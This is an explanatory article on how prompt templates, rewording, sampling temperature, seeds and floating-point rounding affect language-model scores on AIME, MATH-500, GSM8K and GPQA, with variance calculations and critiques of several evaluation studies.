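# How prompt wording and random noise affect scores on AIME, MATH-500, GSM8K and GPQA

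## What do the four benchmarks test, and how is a score made?

AIME, MATH-500, GSM8K and GPQA are benchmarks, which are sets of questions that researchers use to compare language models. The first three test mathematics, and GPQA tests science. Each question has one known answer. A program checks the model's answers against the key, and the score is the percentage that match. Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025) chose these four for *RCScore*, a study of how instructions affect models, because developers feature them prominently in their technical reports.

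Whoever runs a benchmark must decide what text to put around each question, how randomly the model should choose its words, how to find the answer in long working, and how many attempts to average. Each of these decisions can change the score. So can chance, which makes a gap of two or three points between models hard to interpret.

### The questions

GSM8K is the easiest of the four. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had people write 8,500 grade-school word problems, each needing two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one sample from the paper, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party, where three people drink 3 cans each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. The solver must work out how many cans are left, and the correct answer is 14. The printed solution mistakenly counts 3 extra cans as drunk and gives 11, so a grader using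 that key would mark a correct answer wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors serious enough to break them. Evaluators score models only on the test portion, which has 1,319 questions according to OpenAI's *Dataset Card for GSM8K*.

MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American school competitions and set 5,000 of them aside for testing. The best model they tried got 6.9% right, while a computer science PhD student who did not much like mathematics got 40% on a sample of twenty. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, needed more problems to train on, so they moved 4,500 of the test problems into their training set and kept the other 500, chosen uniformly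 at random, for evaluation. The best system in that paper solved 78% of those 500. Correct answers can be fractions, pairs of coordinates or polynomials as well as whole numbers.

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong school students. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) sets 15 questions to be answered in three hours, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. The median contestant in 2026 solved six. The exam has had two versions a year, AIME I on the main date and AIME II for students who could not make it, so a year's benchmark has 30 questions. The MAA has dropped the second date for 2027, so the next set will have only 15. A new exam every year helps evaluators because a model whose training ended before the exam cannot have seen the questions.

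GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) consists of four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answer. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% right, even with free use of the web and an average of more than half an hour per question. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65%. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, lists three nested versions of 546, 448 and 198 questions. Most evaluators report scores on the smallest, GPQA Diamond, which keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. *USA* also gives 65% as the expert score on Diamond, but that seems too low for questions selected this way and fits a larger version better.

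| Benchmark | Questions | Form of the answer | Value of one question, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (one year) | 30 | integer from 0 to 999 | 3.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | one of four letters | 0.5 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | number or expression | 0.2 |
| GSM8K (test set) | 1,319 | integer | 0.08 |

One AIME question therefore counts for as much as 44 GSM8K questions. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports the two halves of AIME 2025 separately, with one final answer per question. Each half has fifteen questions, so only sixteen scores are possible, and the paper's tables contain 40.0, 46.7 and 53.3 with nothing in between.

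Blind guessing earns 25% on GPQA but only about 0.1% on AIME. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. A model could reach that score by knowing just under a fifth of the answers and guessing the rest.

### One AIME question, from dataset to score

Question 7 of the 1989 AIME is a short example, though it is older than the questions evaluators normally use. The task is to find the integer k that, when added to 36, 300 and 596, gives the squares of three consecutive terms of an arithmetic sequence. The answer is 925, since the sums are then 31², 35² and 39². The dataset stores the question text and the number 925.

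The evaluator's software first wraps the question in a prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds every question of the benchmark. The template includes an instruction, which for AIME is typically to solve the problem step by step and put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around it. A system message may come before the template. This is a general text about how the model should behave, often just "You are a helpful assistant", and many evaluators leave it out.

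A chat template surrounds the whole prompt with markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the model should start writing. The model's developer prescribes these markers. Evaluators seldom check the template, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, lists outdated chat templates among the reasons one model can score differently from one host to another.

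The model now writes its solution one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every possible token *i* a raw value *z*, and the software turns these values into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature, *T*, controls how randomly the model picks each token. Suppose that at *T* = 1 one token has a probability of 80% and the only other option has 20%. At *T* = 0.6 the split becomes 91 to 9, and as *T* approaches zero the first token's probability approaches 100%. At a temperature of zero the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Cobbe and colleagues scored GSM8K that way, with a single answer per question. Agarwal and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for seven of their eight models, together with a "top-p" of 0.95, which limits the choice to the smallest group of tokens that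 holds 95% of the probability. With these settings, the same model may reach 925 on one attempt and a different number on the next. This random sampling is the main source of run-to-run noise.

Next, a program extracts the answer by searching the output for the box and reading its contents. Grading AIME is then trivial, because the program only has to check whether two integers are equal. On MATH-500, the grader has to recognise when different strings mean the same thing. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a grader that ignores spaces, accepts an answer with or without its units, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, and allows the factors of a polynomial in any order. Other teams wrote different rules, and *Skywork-Math* (2024) found that accuracy on MATH differed by up to 5% between them. Where no simple rule works, some evaluators use an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether the answer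 matches the reference.

The last step is averaging. One pass of the model over all the questions is a run, and the share of questions it gets right with one attempt each is pass@1. Most evaluators now make several runs and report the mean, written avg@N for N runs. If the benchmark has *Q* questions and the model solves question *i* on *c* of its *N* attempts, then

$$\text{avg@}N = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\frac{c_i}{N}$$

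A model that finds 925 on six of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75 for the question. Similar-looking labels can refer to much more generous scoring methods. Cobbe and colleagues also reported "test@100", the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 100 guesses. Six correct attempts out of eight would earn a full point under that kind of count, and also under majority voting, which scores only the most frequent answer.

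Smaller benchmarks tend to be run more times. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) sampled 32 answers for each AIME 2026 question and four for each MATH-500 question, and Epoch AI puts the usual number for GPQA Diamond at 8 to 32. Running AIME 32 times yields 960 answers to the same 30 questions. The extra runs make the average a steadier measure of how the model does on those questions, but provide little more information about how it would do on 30 others.

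### Four libraries, four prompts

There is no standard way to do any of these steps. GPQA Diamond should be the simplest case, since its questions and options are fixed and only the template and settings vary. Epoch AI collected the templates and settings from four widely used evaluation libraries.

| Library | Instruction and order | Option labels | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
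| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | Asks for the correct answer, gives question and options, ends with "Let's think step by step" | (A) | none | 0.0 |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Instruction first: think step by step, then finish with a line holding "Answer:" and the letter | A) | varies with the model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Question and options first, then a request for the final answer as a letter | (A) | none | 1.0 |
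| openbench (Groq) | As simple-evals, without the request to think step by step | A) | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

(Reasoning models are those whose developers trained them to write a long chain of working before they answer. The zero in the first row applies to models that the library reaches over the internet, and that library has further templates for other set-ups.)

Even the two libraries that come from the same company, of the four, differ in the order of the parts, the labels, the wording and the temperature. The template shown for lm-evaluation-harness does not specify an answer format, so its extraction program has to handle varied phrasing, while simple-evals and openbench specify exactly how the last line should be written. Users can override any of these defaults. A GPQA Diamond score quoted without its template and settings could therefore have come from any of these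 setups or from a custom one.

### Four kinds of change

"Prompt variation" is a loose term, and people use it for at least four different things.

The narrowest change to a prompt is rewording the instruction while leaving the question as it is. Jang and colleagues wrote their instruction as a statement, a question, an exclamation and a command, keeping the main verbs the same. The command begins "Solve the problem step by step", and the exclamation begins "How important it is to solve the problem step by step!" We would not expect a person's answer to depend on which one they read. Openbench's prompt differs from that of simple-evals by omitting the request for step-by-step thinking, which goes a little beyond rewording because it removes part of the instruction.

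Evaluators can also change the layout or the settings. For example, they can write "(A)" instead of "A)", put the question above or below the instruction, include or omit a system message, or raise the temperature. Shuffling the options of a GPQA question is the same kind of change, provided that the answer key is updated to match. Removing the options is a borderline case. Jang and colleagues did this for GPQA Diamond to test reasoning without answer options. The right answer stays the same, but guessing no longer earns 25% on average, so their GPQA scores are not comparable with ordinary ones.

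Rewording the question itself is riskier because it can change the answer. The 1989 problem can be reworded as "Which integer turns 36, 300 and 596 into the squares of three evenly spaced numbers when added to each?" and the answer is still 925. But a careless paraphraser might replace "three consecutive terms of an arithmetic sequence" with "three consecutive integers", which leaves the problem with no solution. Anyone who tests models on paraphrased questions has to check that each one still has its original answer.

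Changing the problem's numbers or logic produces a new problem. Raising each of the three numbers by 25 changes k to 900, and asking for the middle term of the sequence instead of k changes the answer to 35. A model that solves the original but fails the new problem may have memorised the original, or the new problem may be harder.

Only the first three kinds of change should leave the correct answer unchanged, so only they are relevant to prompt sensitivity, which is how much a model's accuracy changes between prompts that ask for the same thing. If accuracy falls when the numbers in a problem change, that is evidence about how well the model's mathematics carries over to new problems. Adding that drop to the effect of wording makes models look more sensitive to phrasing than they are.

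## How much does a score vary when nothing is changed?

When a small reasoning model answers the same 30 AIME questions twice with the same prompt and settings, its two scores typically differ by five or six percentage points and sometimes by fifteen. Someone who rewords the prompt between runs will see gaps this large even if the wording has no effect, so they need to know the size of this noise before they can detect an effect of wording. The noise is largest on AIME, smaller on GPQA Diamond and smaller still on MATH-500, mostly because each of these benchmarks has more questions than the one before.

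### Two sources of uncertainty

Suppose a benchmark has *Q* questions and the model answers question *i* correctly with probability *pᵢ*. For a question that the model always solves, *pᵢ* is 1, and for one that is beyond it, *pᵢ* is 0. In a single run the result on each question is either right or wrong, and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). This is 0.25 when the odds are even and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails, so only the questions it sometimes solves produce any noise. The random draws for one question do not affect the next, so the variances add up. The score is the sum of the results divided by *Q*, which means dividing the summed variance by *Q*²:

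$$\sigma^2_{\text{run}} = \frac{1}{Q^2}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} p_i(1-p_i)$$

Run-to-run noise is one source of uncertainty in a score. The other is question-sampling error, which comes from the choice of questions. The MAA could have set 30 different problems, some harder for the model and others easier. If we treat the questions as random draws from a large pool, the variance of the model's average over *Q* of them is Var(*pᵢ*)/*Q*.

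The two parts add up to something simple. Write *p* for the average of the *pᵢ* and *m* for the average of their squares. The average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) is then *p* − *m*, and Var(*pᵢ*) is *m* − *p*², so *m* cancels:

$$\frac{p-m}{Q} + \frac{m-p^2}{Q} = \frac{p(1-p)}{Q}$$

The result is the binomial variance, the same as for counting heads in *Q* tosses of a weighted coin. Its square root is the standard error of a single run, the typical distance between the measured score and the value it estimates. Readers can calculate it from a published score and the number of questions. It is 9.1 points for a score of 50% on AIME, 3.6 for 50% on GPQA Diamond, 1.3 for 90% on MATH-500 and 0.6 for 95% on GSM8K.

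Averaging *N* runs reduces only the first part:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{Q}\left(\frac{p-m}{N} + \text{Var}(p_i)\right)}$$

How much repeating the test helps depends on the model. If a model always solves the same 15 AIME questions and never solves the other 15, it scores 50% in every run, and repeating the test adds no information. A second model that has a 50% chance of solving each of the 30 questions also averages 50%, but its scores vary widely between runs, and averaging enough runs removes nearly all the uncertainty. The binomial formula gives both models a standard error of 9.1 points. Real models fall between these two cases, and the only way to find out where is to run the test repeatedly.

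### Sixty-four runs of the same test

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, published the results of 64 runs for each of four models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. The models are the 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a family of small reasoning models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1. All runs used a temperature of 0.6.

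The smallest model averaged 31.2% on AIME 2024. Its two worst runs scored 20.0% and its three best scored 43.3%, a difference of seven questions. Its first four runs happened to average 25.0%, so an evaluator who stopped there would have reported a score six points too low.

Zhu and colleagues calculated how many runs each model would need for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus one point. They did not report the standard deviation of the runs, which is the typical distance of a single run from the average, but it can be calculated from the number of runs needed. The smallest model would need 93 runs on AIME 2024. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side, so the standard deviation of one run is √93/1.645, or 5.9 points. Calculating it directly from the 64 scores also gives 5.9.

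| Model and benchmark | Average | Lowest and highest run | Runs needed for ±1 | Run-to-run standard deviation | Binomial standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 31.2 | 20.0, 43.3 | 93 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 54.4 | 36.7, 70.0 | 116 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| 14B, AIME 2024 | 69.2 | 56.7, 80.0 | 73 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 71.8 | 60.0, 83.3 | 76 | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| 1.5B, GPQA Diamond | 40.3 | 34.3, 48.0 | 26 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
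| 7B, GPQA Diamond | 54.7 | 47.0, 63.6 | 28 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 14B, GPQA Diamond | 61.3 | 55.6, 65.2 | 14 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 32B, GPQA Diamond | 67.4 | 61.1, 75.8 | 14 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

(The last two columns are calculations from the published numbers. Zhu and colleagues always put the correct GPQA option first, which tends to raise scores, so the GPQA averages are not comparable with ordinary ones.)

The models' score ranges overlap a good deal. The best AIME run of the 1.5B model scored higher than the worst run of the 7B model, although the 7B model scores 23 points higher on average. One run of the 7B model reached 70.0%, slightly above the 14B model's average.

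In every row, the run-to-run standard deviation is below the binomial value, as it must be, and the remaining variance comes from the sampling of questions. For the 1.5B model on AIME 2024, the binomial variance is 8.5² and the run-to-run variance is 5.9², which leaves about 6.0² for the choice of questions, so the two sources contribute about equally. On GPQA Diamond, nearly four fifths of that model's variance is run-to-run, which suggests that it answered most of the questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others.

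With these figures it is easy to see what more runs achieve on AIME 2024:

| Runs averaged | Run-to-run part | Question-sampling part | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

Going from one run to four is worth the extra compute. After 16 runs, further runs barely reduce the total uncertainty, because what remains comes from the choice of questions. For example, all four models scored lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, by 8, 14, 17 and 15 points, and running the 2024 questions more times would not have shown this. The 2025 exam may have been harder for these models, or some of the 2024 questions may have been in their training data.

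The total column matters for claims about how good a model is at contest mathematics, while the run-to-run column matters most for comparing two prompts on the same 30 questions, since the choice of questions affects both prompts. The difference between two averages has √2 times the noise of each one. If the wording made no difference at all, the gap between two prompts on AIME 2024 would have a standard deviation of 8.3 points with one run each, 2.1 with 16 and 1.0 with 64.

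### How many runs are enough?

DeepSeek reported averages of 64 runs for all its benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues object to using one number everywhere and propose a rule instead. The evaluator chooses a margin of error *ε* and a confidence level, with *z* as the matching number of standard errors, and estimates the standard deviation *s* from a first batch of runs. The number of runs should then be at least

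$$N \ge \left(\frac{z\,s}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

If the first batch was too small, the evaluator adds the missing runs, estimates *s* again and repeats the check. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. For a margin of one point, the rule gave 69 to 116 runs on AIME and 14 to 28 on GPQA Diamond.

The rule is sound for its purpose, and the benchmarks do differ, but differences between models on the same benchmark are less certain. An estimate of *s*² from about 90 runs is off by about 15%, so the figure of 93 runs for the smallest model could easily have been 80 or 107.

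Zhu and colleagues also checked whether their earlier 64-run averages fell inside the new intervals of plus or minus one point. Nine of the twelve did, and the team took the three misses as further evidence that the right *N* depends on the model and the benchmark. But the earlier averages also contain random error, so if the two sets of runs were independent, chance alone would produce about three misses in twelve. Only the largest miss, 2.7 points for the 32B model on AIME 2025, looks too big to be due to chance.

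A more serious limit is that the rule covers only run-to-run noise. After 93 runs, the interval of plus or minus one point describes the model's average on those 30 questions. The six points of question-sampling error remain, and an evaluator can reduce them only by adding questions. Reducing that error to the same margin would take about 3,000 questions of the same kind, and the AIME has 30 a year.

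### Other models, other laboratories

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) also found a similar amount of noise. The researchers tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, a set of 40 easier contest problems. They ran each model 20 times with different random seeds, on the same hardware and software, at a temperature of 0.8.

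They describe the standard deviations across seeds as 5 to 15 percentage points, but 15 cannot be right for AIME. Since *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) never exceeds 0.25, the run-to-run standard deviation on 30 questions cannot exceed 9.1 points. Fifteen points is more plausible as the gap between a model's best and worst seeds.

Their main results table, which covers more models and uses ten seeds for AIME, fits the formula better. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B DeepSeek model averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and the 7B model averaged 52.3% with a standard deviation of 6.3. Zhu and colleagues' runs of the same two models imply standard deviations of 5.9 and 6.5, which is close agreement given that ten runs estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value. The largest standard deviation for AIME 2024, 8.9 points for a model called OpenR1, nearly reaches the ceiling.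 This is probably due to chance in a sample of ten runs, since a true value that high would require the model to have close to a 50% chance of getting each question right.

On MATH-500, the scores of both DeepSeek models had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. This estimate comes from only three seeds, so the true value could well be twice as high, but it is certainly far smaller than on AIME. The variation is smaller because MATH-500 has more than sixteen times as many questions, and these models solve most of them every time.

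Hochlehnert and colleagues also examined how much averages of one to ten runs vary, and they recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. That is a sensible minimum, but on AIME 2024 ten runs still leave run-to-run noise of about 1.9 points in an average and 2.6 points in the difference between two averages. Many gains that developers had reported for new training methods turned out to be no larger than that kind of noise.

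Potamitis, Klein and Arora (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, made repetition the point of the exercise. They ran every combination of model, method and task ten times and published confidence intervals along with the averages. The seven tasks range from arithmetic puzzles and contest mathematics to programming and writing sonnets. GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA are not among them, and the published averages pool all seven tasks. Four reasoning models came out almost level:

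| Model | Average and confidence interval |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.7 ± 4.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.5 ± 5.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.2 ± 12.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.7 ± 4.5 |

Qwen3's interval contains the averages of all the other models, so this ranking means very little. Potamitis and colleagues conclude that Qwen3 is the least stable of the four and that a higher price does not bring more stability. The second conclusion may be right, but the intervals probably measure more than run-to-run noise. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 36 points for Qwen3. Rerunning a whole set of questions rarely changes a score that much, but pooling easy and hard tasks easily produces such a spread.

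They also tested eleven reasoning methods, which are procedures for getting better answers from an ordinary model, on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. The intervals ranged from ±0.8 to ±4.5 points. When they clarified the prompts and made answer extraction more tolerant, the average for plain prompting rose from 3.0 to 31.3, while its interval narrowed from ±0.8 to ±0.7. The other methods also improved greatly, and their intervals narrowed slightly. A score can therefore be very repeatable and still be far too low, because an extraction program that misreads answers will misread them in every run.

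By 2026, averaging several answers per question had become routine, though often with fewer runs than these results call for. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used eight answers per question on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 and one other contest to test a training method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the solution. If the paper's models are about as noisy as the DeepSeek ones, eight runs leave roughly two points of noise in each model's score on a single AIME set. The headline figures average four contests and three models, which reduces the noise in a before-and-after difference to about 0.9 points. A fall of 16.9 points in one configuration is therefore clearly real, and another of 2.8 points is probably real, but a third change, from 15.8% to 15.2%, could easily be chance. This estimate covers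 only randomness in answering, and retraining the same model from a different seed would add more variation.

### Repeating one seed

Averaging repeated runs makes a score less uncertain only if the runs are independent. A computer generates its random draws from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed produces the same draws. If sixteen runs share a seed and nothing else differs, they all give the same result, so their average is as uncertain as a single run.

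Zhu and colleagues tested this setup by running each model 16 times with each of 16 randomly chosen seeds. With the 1.5B model, 37 of the 48 combinations of seed and benchmark had reached their final average on the first run, and the other 11 had reached it by the second. This helped persuade them that 16 repeats were enough, but the averages for different seeds ranged from 18.3% to 36.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Averages of 16 independent runs would have had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the repeats removed very little of the noise despite using 16 times the computing power.

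Some seeds reversed the ranking of the models. With seed 7716, the 7B model averaged 65.0% on AIME 2024 and the 14B model 62.7%, although the 14B model is about 15 points better over 64 varied runs. A developer could also easily inflate a result by trying 16 seeds with one run each and publishing the best score, which they can expect to be about ten points above the model's real average.

The same problem may affect Zhu and colleagues' estimate of how much scores vary by chance. They repeated the entire 64-run test for 20 models with identical settings, and for 18 of the 20, the two AIME 2024 averages differed by 0.0 points. Two independent averages of 64 runs should differ by nearly a point, and would agree to within rounding only about one time in 25. The software was supposed to pick a new seed for every answer, but it most likely started both tests from the same default seed. The "baseline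 fluctuation" that they use to judge every other change is therefore far too small, which makes effects of one or two points look more meaningful than they are.

Another experiment in the same paper gives a better baseline. Zhu and colleagues split each of 16 models across two graphics processors (GPUs) instead of running it on one. This should not affect a model's ability, but it changes the rounding enough to alter the answers it generates. Scores changed by an average of 0.99 points on AIME 2024, 0.71 on AIME 2025 and 0.44 on GPQA Diamond. The variance formula predicts about 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 from chance alone.

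### Why a temperature of zero does not help

Even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draws, the same prompt often produces different answers on different runs because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

Most evaluators run models in BF16, a number format that takes up little memory but is coarse. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 again. A GPU splits long sums into parts and adds them in an order that depends on the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size (how many questions the software processes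 together).

These errors are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely, which happens often in long solutions. At one such point in Yuan and colleagues' tests, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different set-up, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two solutions differed from that word on, which can lead to different final answers.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, which covered every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. On AIME 2024, the 7B DeepSeek model's outputs diverged between set-ups on every question, after an average of 46 tokens. The lengths of its solutions to the same question had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. On the six set-ups with A100 GPUs, it scored 46.7, 46.7, 36.7, 43.3, 53.3 and 46.7%. Across all twelve, the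 standard deviation of its score was 9.2 points, at least as large as the noise from ordinary sampling.

Two models that do not write long chains of reasoning varied much less, by 1.7 and 1.9 points. Their answers are shorter, so a changed word has less text after it to affect. They also solve few AIME questions, so fewer results can flip between right and wrong. On MATH-500, all four models had standard deviations between 0.8 and 1.6 points.

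A more precise number format, FP32, removes nearly all of this variation. With it, the 7B model scored 43.3% on all six A100 set-ups, and fewer than 6% of its MATH-500 solutions differed at any point. FP32 takes twice the memory and running time of BF16, so Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the model in BF16 but calculates in FP32 and needs about a third less memory than full FP32. They recommend using FP32 when reporting a single greedy run, and otherwise reporting several sampled runs with error bars.

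A score can be exactly reproducible and still be an imprecise estimate. The greedy FP32 run produces one solution to each problem, and a harmless change, such as an extra space in the prompt, could lead to a different one. When Yuan and colleagues sampled the same model 64 times at a temperature of 0.7, it averaged about 54% on AIME 2024, eleven points more than the 43.3% from the greedy FP32 run. Part of that gap may be a real disadvantage of greedy decoding, since five of the six BF16 runs also scored below 50%.

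They also argue that rounding adds to the noise from random sampling, so evaluators using BF16 need more runs. Their AIME results offer little support for this. For the 7B model, averages of 16 sampled runs varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. Sampling noise alone would produce about 1.6. With 64 runs, BF16 varied less than FP32, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.7. Rounding seems to act like a change of seed, replacing one set of random paths with another and leaving the spread about the same.

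Variation between seeds could also explain much of the difference in scores between computers. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same models on five computing clusters and found that average AIME 2024 scores differed by up to six points for the 7B DeepSeek model and up to eight for a 1.5B model. They attribute the gaps to hardware and software, but with ten seeds per cluster, the highest and lowest of five averages would typically differ by four or five points even on identical machines. A six-point gap is therefore unremarkable, while an eight-point gap would occur by chance only a few times in a hundred.

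## How much does rewording the instruction change accuracy?

Rewording an instruction usually changes a model's accuracy by too little to measure if the meaning stays the same. The largest shift reported in the main study of these four benchmarks, 16.7 points on AIME, is about what chance would produce in a test of that size. The best evidence of a real effect comes from small models on GSM8K, whose scores moved by five to seven points, but this effect nearly disappeared without random sampling. Rewording can have larger effects when it changes the task, for example by telling the model to answer without any working.

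### One instruction in four grammatical forms

In the main study, RCScore, Jang and colleagues tested ten open models from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. The models have between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model. The researchers placed the instruction after each problem and worded it as a statement, a question, an exclamation or a command. The question form begins "Could you solve the problem step by step?" and the exclamation ends "What a necessity it is to suggest the answer in the following format!" All four versions then show the same layout, with a line for the solution and a line for the answer.

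Jang and colleagues tested each model with greedy decoding and with what they call beam search, a method that develops several candidate answers in parallel. The settings they list for the second mode (a temperature of 1.0, top-k of 50 and top-p of 0.9) are those of random sampling, so "sampling" is the clearer name. Answers could be at most 2,048 tokens long, which is plenty for GSM8K but may have cut off some AIME solutions. Every AIME score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers, so each seems to come from a single run.

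With sampling, Qwen 2.5-72B scored 30.0% on AIME 2024 when the instruction was a statement, 23.3% when it was a question or a command, and 13.3% when it was an exclamation. The table shows the gap between the best and worst wording for all ten models.

| Benchmark | Sampling: average gap | Sampling: largest gap | Greedy: average gap | Greedy: largest gap | Most that noise should produce on average |
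|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.7 | 16.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 12.4 |
| MATH-500 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2.4 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| GSM8K | 2.6 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

(Gaps are in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies. The last column applies to sampling. The GPQA gaps are small partly because the models had no answer options to choose from and never scored above 9%.)

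### Could chance produce these gaps?

The last column of the table estimates how large the gaps could be if wording had no effect. The highest and lowest of four scores drawn from the same normal distribution differ by 2.06 standard deviations on average. All four wordings used the same questions, so without a wording effect only run-to-run noise could make their scores differ, and the standard deviation of that noise is at most the binomial standard error. Each figure in the column is 2.06 times the binomial standard error, averaged over the ten models.

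On AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, the average gap is below this limit, but the real noise is probably below it too. In the 64-run tests by Zhu and colleagues, run-to-run noise on AIME was about two thirds of the binomial value. If the same holds for these ten models, noise alone would produce an average gap of about 8 points on AIME and 3 on MATH-500, close to the 7.7 and 2.7 observed with sampling.

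The largest reported gap, 16.7 points, is a difference of five questions, with nine correct answers versus four. Under the same assumption, Qwen 2.5-72B has run-to-run noise of about 5 points, so four of its scores would typically span about 10 points. A span of 16.7 points would be unusual for one model picked in advance, but Jang and colleagues reported the widest gap among ten models. That gap would typically be around 15 points even if wording made no difference.

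The AIME scores are also hard to explain by wording. The exclamation was the worst form for Qwen 2.5-72B but the best for Gemma 3-27B, which scored 33.3% with it and 20.0% with the command. With greedy decoding, Qwen scored 20.0% with the exclamation, the statement and the command. Wording may still affect AIME scores, since single runs of 30 questions could easily miss a real effect of several points.

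GSM8K is different. With sampling, the average gap exceeds the most that noise should produce, and three models are responsible:

| Model | Best wording | Worst wording | Gap with sampling | Gap with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | command, 78.4 | exclamation, 71.8 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | question, 88.3 | exclamation, 82.5 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | exclamation, 84.3 | question, 79.1 | 5.2 | 0.6 |

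The standard error for LLaMA 3.2-3B is at most 1.2 points, so its gap is more than five standard errors. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in two thousand tries. Qwen 2.5-7B's gap is even less likely to be due to chance, and that model also scored lowest with the exclamation on MATH-500, at 58.2% compared with 63.0% or more with the other forms. So something about those runs lowered the scores.

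The exclamation was the best form for Qwen 2.5-3B, so the effect was not a general weakness of that wording. The effect also depended on random sampling, since all three gaps shrank to less than two points with greedy decoding. An unusual instruction may make poor continuations slightly more likely, which matters only if the model sometimes samples them. The model may also lay out its answers in a way that the grading program misses. A fault in one run could produce the same gaps, and only repeated runs with each wording would show which explanation is right. The four models with 27 billion parameters or more had gaps of 0.6 to 1.8 points on GSM8K, which is within the range of noise.

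Two wordings can score differently under greedy decoding even if neither is better, because any small change to a prompt can alter a long solution much as a new seed would. A wording's advantage would have to persist on other questions or over many sampled runs to show that the wording is better.

### An index that is highest for small, hard tests

Jang and colleagues summarise each model's response to the four wordings in a Style Sensitivity Index:

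$$\text{SSI} = 5\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\mu} + 0.05\cdot(\max - \min)$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the four accuracies, *μ* is their mean, and the last term is the gap between the best and worst accuracy. With sampling, the index averages 1.83 on AIME, 1.02 on GPQA Diamond, 0.18 on MATH-500 and 0.13 on GSM8K. They conclude that complex, open-ended tasks make models more sensitive to phrasing, and suggest that the clear structure of GSM8K problems makes them less sensitive.

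The formula would give nearly the same ranking if phrasing had no effect. Suppose the only variation is noise at its binomial limit. Then *σ* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*Q*) for a model with accuracy *p* on *Q* questions, and dividing by the mean turns the first term into

$$5\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pQ}}$$

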